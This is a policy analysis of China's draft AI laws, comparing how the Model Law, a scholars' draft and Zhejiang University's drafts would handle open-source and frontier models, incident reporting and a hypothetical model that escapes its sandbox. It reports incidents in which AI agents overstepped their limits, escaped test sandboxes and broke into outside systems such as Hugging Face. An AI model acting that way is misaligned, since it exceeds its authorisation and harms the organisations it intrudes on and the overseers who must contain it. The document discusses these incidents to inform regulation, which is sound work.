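Zhang and colleagues treated open-source AI much more leniently than the Model Law team did. Article 90 makes the provider of a foundation model jointly liable if it knows, or should know, that others are using the model illegally and does nothing, but it exempts open-source models. Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. Read together, the two articles mean that a company that gives an open model away would have no duties under the law. A company that charges for an open model would still be subject to the law but exempt from joint liability.

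Part of the case for lighter rules is the cost of compliance. Chen criticised version 1.0 of the Model Law for treating open models like any others, since their developers may be researchers who cannot afford continuous compliance. Chen also argued that open models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant firms, which tend to keep their best models closed. The argument about control came up again in September 2026, when the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes that included an exemption for open source. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained in an interview on 杭州网 that open-source developers offer their work for free and cannot control what others do with it.

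Shen's argument is persuasive about liability after release, since it would be unfair to punish a developer for failing to supervise strangers. But it does not justify excusing the developer from testing the model before release, when the company still has full control of it, because the company cannot repair every copy afterwards. Chen's point about cost is also weak for frontier developers, because an organisation that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to test it. A narrower exemption could cover small models and academic projects while requiring a safety assessment before anyone releases a very capable model.

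Local officials in Hangzhou have already suggested a middle option. Their draft regulation on the AI industry combines an exemption from liability for open-source data with a graded safety assessment for open-source AI, according to 黄 (2026) in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* ("Hangzhou's new AI rules give open source its own chapter").

### Zhejiang University's theory of mismatch

A team at Zhejiang University, also in Hangzhou, worked on its national draft while doing research for that regulation. It released version 1.0 on 24 September 2026, after visiting more than 20 AI and internet companies and cutting the text from 174 articles to 99. 财新's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) ("Zhejiang University's draft AI law is out") emphasised copyright, liability for false answers, deepfakes, and companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer in the DigiChina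 forum, had predicted in 2023 that filings and assessments would overlap.

红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) ("Zhejiang University releases its expert draft AI law") describes a draft whose main idea is that risk comes from a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgement is, and the task people give it. The draft grades a system's ability to act in four steps, from assistance to autonomous execution. It also grades "cognitive maturity" in four steps, by qualities such as accuracy, resistance to errors and how easily people can take over. Tasks have a low, ordinary or high impact, and any task that touches life and health or public safety is presumed to have a high one. A company would have to assess each version of a system for a particular use and setting, and repeat the assessment when either changes. The draft would also ban some applications at every stage, including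 development, but the article does not list them.

No account of the draft mentions a clause on frontier models or loss of control. One of the 99 articles may still contain such a clause, but the published reasoning makes an important one unlikely. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the theory at the launch, told 红星新闻 that the risk lies in the mismatch, not in how powerful the machine is. Sun (2026), in *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), an essay published three months earlier, names loss of control as a long-term worry but argues that "risk anxiety" should not lead legislation. Sun thinks it is a fallacy to expect bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence to arrive together, because several risks are less likely to occur jointly than any one of them alone. The point about probability is correct, but it does not show that loss of control by itself is unlikely, or that legislation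 on it can wait.

Sun considers a mismatch more dangerous when a system's power to act exceeds its judgement, which fairly describes an agent that breaks out of its test environment to pursue a task. But such a mismatch is hard to measure, and Sun admits that the drafters still have to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch.

Version 2.0 of Zhejiang University's draft AI law, released on 7 November, added rules for agents. An agent may not widen its own permissions by reinterpreting its task or calling other tools, and its user can pause it. Providers and deployers must isolate login credentials and prevent malicious takeovers, according to 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* ("Zhejiang University releases version 2.0 of its draft AI law"). The examples involve food orders and bank transfers. The limit on permissions would also suit a more dangerous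 agent, but it works only if the agent still responds to outside commands.

### One escaped model under three drafts

| | Model Law 1.0 (2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) | Zhejiang drafts (2026), as described in the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for extra duties | Negative list; any foundation model | Critical AI, by use or scale; general AI | Mismatch; high-impact tasks; agents |
| Duties before release | Permit before development if listed; safety testing for all | Risk assessment | Assessment of each version for its use and setting |
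| Incident reporting | Developer tells provider, who tells users and regulator | Developers and providers report major incidents to regulator | Companies keep records of serious incidents; no duty to report mentioned |
| Power to halt | Regulator can suspend development that may cause harm | Regulator can seize equipment used illegally and suspend business for serious violations | User can pause an agent; no regulator's power mentioned |
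| Research and internal use | Covers development; most provider duties require outside users | Excludes scientific research; internal use unclear | Covers development and testing |
| Open-source models | No special treatment | Excludes free open-source AI; no joint liability for other open foundation models | No rule mentioned |
| Heaviest company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of turnover | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | None mentioned |

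Suppose a large general-purpose model escapes from its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reaches other computers on its developer's network. The engineers repair the sandbox, and the company uses the model internally to write code for six months before publishing the weights for free. The real counterpart to this example is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Britain's AI Security Institute tested in August 2026.

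Under the Model Law, if the model is on the negative list, the company needed a permit before training, and the regulator could order it to suspend development after the escape. But the regulator might never hear of the escape. Article 34 requires the developer to deal with an incident and notify the provider, and only the provider has to report to the authorities. A company that uses a model only internally is not a provider under Article 71, so nobody has to report the escape. The outside supervisors required by Article 43 might find out, but they have no duty to report it. The company becomes a provider when it publishes the model, because the definition includes free services to the public. If the model is not on the list, the company can file its safety self-assessment up to ten working days after the weights are online, when a suspension order can no longer affect the copies.

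Zhang and colleagues' draft handles the escape better. Article 43 requires developers themselves to report major incidents, and Article 77 would require this developer to send its safety assessments to the regulator. The company's lawyers would argue that training and testing are "AI scientific research activities", which Article 95 excludes, and the draft has no definition that would settle the point. During the six months of internal use, the model may have too few users to count as critical AI, and the general risk assessment is due only before the company provides a product or service. Once the company gives the weights away, the model counts as free and open-source AI and the law no longer applies to it. The exclusion therefore rewards an irreversible release, since a company that kept the same model closed and sold access to it would still have to assess it and report major incidents.

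Under the Zhejiang draft, the company would have to assess this version of the model for its internal use. The model's escape from its sandbox during a test should lower its maturity grade, which depends partly on whether the system stays within set limits. Sun proposes giving simpler tasks to systems that perform poorly. That works for a diagnostic program that struggles with rare diseases, because the harm it can do depends on the cases doctors give it. Simpler tasks would not contain this model, which escaped before anyone had given it an important task.

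## Whether a national AI law would cover frontier safety

China has no national AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the government has not published an official draft of one, so its plans and announcements are the best available evidence of how far work on a law has come and what officials want from it.

### A law in preparation since 2023

The State Council's 2023 legislative plan included preparing a draft AI law for review, according to Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023). Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) interpreted the next plan to mean that the draft would go to the NPC Standing Committee that year, but the Committee never took it up. In May 2025, Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) observed that the law had not moved up the State Council's list of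 priorities. The Standing Committee gave it only preparatory status that year, according to BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*.

Official language in early 2026 was also cautious. 环球时报 (2026) reported that in March the Standing Committee promised to strengthen legislative research on AI, which commits it only to studying the subject.

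Both bodies released their plans for the year on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The Standing Committee's plan (全国人大常委会, 2026) continues 15 bills from earlier sessions and schedules 19 for a first reading, but AI is in neither group. It is listed under preparatory projects (预备审议项目), which include 22 named laws to write or revise and four subjects that do not yet have a title. The four subjects are the "healthy development" of AI, online violence, taxation and support for farming. No item in the plan has a weaker status than these. The bodies responsible are to speed up research and drafting, and the Committee will schedule a review "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议).

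The Committee may depart from this order and take up other legislation at a suitable time if the Party leadership's decisions require it. It mentions national security and new technology-driven industries as possible grounds. A political decision could therefore bring an AI bill forward quickly. But the Committee normally reads a bill three times and meets about every two months, so even if a draft arrived at the start of 2027, a vote would probably not come before the middle of the year.

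The State Council sounds more eager. In its own plan, it wants to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI, as quoted in 法治日报's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) ("Experts' advice as China moves to speed up AI legislation"). But it mentions no draft in that passage and sets no date.

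The latest promise came on 3 November from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, announced faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to 财新's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to speed up foundational, comprehensive AI legislation"). As a separate task, Wang promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, together with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. The life cycle includes training and testing, which is encouraging for frontier safety, but Wang mentioned it when describing the standards and said nothing comparable about the comprehensive law.

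Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under lighter rules. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'") reports that, in return, developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. This duty could become the law's most useful contribution to frontier safety if the law covers incidents inside a laboratory and names an authority to receive the reports.

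### Incidents as a reason to legislate

The case for expecting the law to include frontier duties begins with incidents in 2026. *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("How China and the US can cooperate to prevent AI 'loss of control'"), an essay by the law professor Zheng Youde, describes an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills in which agents exploited weaknesses in their sandbox, entered the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and read private data (郑, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to 凤凰网. At the November briefing, Wang Ruomeng cited the year's incidents in arguing for common safety standards and joint warning of risks (新浪财经, 2026).

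Chinese researchers have also reproduced the behaviour. Hu Naying works on safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In 呼 (2026), *AI越界警示* ("A warning from AI that oversteps its bounds"), Hu writes that in CAICT's own tests some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. TC260 relied on industry reports when it described such incidents in version 3.0 of its framework, but officials drafting a law can now cite a state institute.

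Hu concludes that risk management should cover research and testing as well as deployment, with duties graded by a model's capability and potential harm. Hu also says that companies should report incidents and protect their model weights, and that someone should be clearly responsible for dangerous training and tests. Independent testers would examine highly autonomous models before release, and again after a major update or when a model gets new tools or wider permissions. These proposals would require much more of frontier developers than any Chinese rule now in force.

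But Hu argues for what China should do and does not say whether it should act through a law, a ministry rule or a standard. Liu Yanhong, of the China University of Political Science and Law, explicitly calls for Chinese AI legislation to eliminate technical risks, and recommends a coordinated body of law rather than one unified statute or scattered rules, according to 检察日报's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) ("How should legislation tackle the problems of AI governance?"). Neither scholar predicts what the legislature will accept.

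In late 2025, however, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter. It made that judgement before the incidents and may have changed its view since. The legislature's low ranking of the AI law, which dates from April at the latest, also came before the incidents and may have changed too. The Standing Committee approved its 2026 plan in principle in December 2025. If it keeps to that calendar, the 2027 plan will soon better show whether the incidents changed its priorities.

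### A law for industry, data and liability

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has different priorities. In the July 2026 interviews in 法治日报, Zhi says the law should give prominence to encouraging innovation and remove obstacles to the industry. Zhi thinks the most serious gap concerns the supply of data, algorithms and computing power, including how training data can lawfully be used and who owns and profits from it. Zhi also wants liability clearly divided among developers, providers and users.

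Zhi's argument for this order is reasonable. China already has the Cybersecurity Law, the data and privacy laws, and ministry rules on algorithms and generative AI. Zhi thinks regulators can use these to maintain basic safety, while no existing law settles what data a company may train on. A comprehensive law written before legislators understand the technology and its uses could also end up as a set of empty principles. For now, Zhi would continue with narrow laws and local experiments.

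The way officials have described the law supports Zhi's expectations. At a briefing on legislation, the vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, listed the AI law under the promotion of science and technology, alongside a law for the drone and low-altitude flight industry, according to 环球网 (2026). In July the planning agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up an "AI law" in a statement that otherwise celebrated Chinese models and their downloads, 钛媒体 (2026) reports. Jiang said AI should develop both quickly and steadily.

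A law with "healthy development" in its title can still contain strict duties, since officials use the phrase for growth that stays within limits. The local AI bills now under discussion are all called promotion bills too, yet they include firmer safety provisions than the first ones of 2022, according to 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) ("Local AI laws scout the way"). Courts have also begun to settle one of the subjects on Zhi's list. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to harm from generative AI, and its commentary says that developers and providers owe a greater duty of care when a system is more autonomous. That gives companies some reason to test autonomous models carefully, though a court can act only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

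Zhi would raise the requirements for safety assessment and algorithm registration from ministry rules to a higher legal rank. This would give assessments more force, and a later standard could add frontier tests to them. Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University Law School, wants the law to specify who decides each question of AI governance and by what procedure. Dai does not mention frontier models in the interview, but the question of who decides applies to them too, since no ministry clearly has the power to halt a training run.

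### Standards and ministry rules without waiting for the law

Frontier safety rules may not require the comprehensive law. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told 检察日报 that China should regulate AI mainly by revising its existing branches of law as problems appear. In the same article, Wu Xuan of Shanghai Normal University described current practice as small, quick steps through ministry rules and other documents. If they are right, a developer should watch the CAC and TC260 more closely than the legislature.

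The amended Cybersecurity Law gives this approach a limited legal basis. Before the vote in October 2025, the legislature's spokesman, Wang Xiang, said the revision would respond to the challenges AI creates online and promote its orderly development, according to China Daily (2025). The new article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting research and key technologies, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. A developer cannot breach the article because it assigns all these tasks to the state.

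The article is useful because ministries need a legal basis for new obligations, and the CAC can now cite a law that calls for AI risk assessment. But a sentence this general would be a weak legal basis for anything as intrusive as a compulsory test before training, so Zhi is probably too generous in considering the article a solid basis for keeping AI controllable.

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents call for improvements in stopping and reversing improper behaviour. To achieve this, a company would need to monitor what its agents do, interrupt them from outside and undo the damage. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the guidelines treat operational loss of control, data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities as security risks. Reuters adds that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that China has not proposed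 independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic supports.

A major standards body has identified 11 threats from AI agents in a 90-page report and proposed eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The newsletter describes this as a move from occasional warnings to systematic governance.

A great advantage of standards is speed. TC260 has published three versions of its framework while the AI law has waited for a first reading. But Morrison Foerster points out that TC260's practice guides are not binding. Ministry rules carry only limited penalties, which a company with billions invested in a model might accept as a cost. The first Chinese tests for loss of control will most likely appear in standards, but somebody would still need the power to make a company take them and to stop it if its model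 fails.

### Capability or use

Hu and the local legislators disagree about what should trigger a duty. Hu would start with a model's capabilities, while most of the local bills grade AI by the risk of its application, according to the magazine 瞭望. These bills require advance assessment for high-risk uses, and disclosure followed by later checks for other uses. The magazine presents them as exploratory work for the national law, and the State Council's plan also mentions regulating important uses.

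There is a good argument for grading by use, which Hu partly accepts. When a model oversteps, the harm can be trivial or disastrous depending on which systems it can reach, so Hu wants assessors to consider permissions and context as well. An agent that looks up the answers to a public test does much less harm than one that enters a company's servers. A regulator can also tell from a system's use which hospital or bank to inspect, and tests of capability are still immature.

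The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and the test had no harmful application. A system that based duties only on use would have given that test a low grade or none. Dong Yulan, an official who works on AI development in Hangzhou, describes a mixed approach in which supervision depends on the scenario, the level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment. That could work for frontier models if high capability were enough to require an assessment even when the use looks harmless.

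### Models that the public cannot use

The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. This exemption made sense when regulators worried mostly about chatbot output, but it also allows a laboratory to run its most capable model internally with no time limit.

Wang Ruomeng's life-cycle standards and Hu's proposals could both help close this gap, and Wang's call for disclosure covers developers as well as operators. Zheng gives the best reason for caution, arguing that a few cases of overstepping in special test conditions do not show that AI is generally out of control and do not justify suspending research. Zheng wants regulators to consider separately what has already happened, how likely it is to happen again, and what to do about it.

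That is a sound objection to a pause, but a weak one to requiring companies to report when a model escapes. Reporting would be a small burden on a company and would not stop its research. It would also supply the evidence Zheng wants, because outsiders cannot know how often models escape if companies may keep escapes secret. Requiring a permit for every large training run would be harder to defend on the present evidence.

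### Open-weight models

The Chinese government has allowed the country's leading developers to openly release some of their best models. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, concludes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Openness has a clear benefit in wide adoption. A study by MIT and Hugging Face, cited by 凤凰网, found that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 percent of global downloads over a year, ahead of the American share of 15.8 percent. Wang promised at the same briefing that China would keep encouraging openness.

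There is also a safety argument for openness. Reuters reports in The Straits Times that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions were less helpful for the forensic work.

The opposing evidence concerns safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind the best closed models in capability but much further behind in safety. Kimi K3's escape from a British sandbox in August made it harder to treat weak safeguards as a problem only in foreign models.

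A ban on open release looks very unlikely. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that Beijing may introduce graded rules (分级管理). In *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI judged in October that even new export controls on AI were "not the end of open weight". Graded rules could exempt most models and require an independent test before the most capable ones are released. Developers may accept this more readily than expected, since Concordia AI also reports a staged release of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used.

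### Rivalry with the United States

Competition with the United States gives Chinese legislators a strong reason not to slow their companies. President Trump has rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, and insists that the United States must stay ahead. Zheng finds it odd that the American companies issuing warnings continue to race, and suspects that the warnings may also serve their commercial interests. A Chinese official who proposed a costly licence for frontier training would have to explain why China should accept a burden that the United States refuses. Zheng also wants governments to consider the economic cost of delay, citing a World Trade Organization estimate that AI could add 12 to 13 percent to global output by 2040 if poorer countries catch up digitally and adopt suitable policies.

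The same rivalry can favour restraint, because an escaped model could spread beyond the country that built it. 凤凰网 reported that Xi and Trump agreed at their September 2026 meeting to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing can pass on a warning about a Chinese model only if the developer has told the government, so the channel gives it a practical reason to require developers to report incidents.

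Zheng discusses proposals by American experts that would go further, including a hotline for urgent AI safety problems and shared research on controlling models. None of them requires the two countries to adopt the same law, or either to stop training. Zheng would still exclude model weights, trade secrets, sensitive training data and anything that directly increases dangerous capabilities from such cooperation. A national law could still impose duties that slow development only a little, such as testing and reporting. A compulsory halt to training would be much harder to defend against the argument about falling behind, unless both governments agreed to it.
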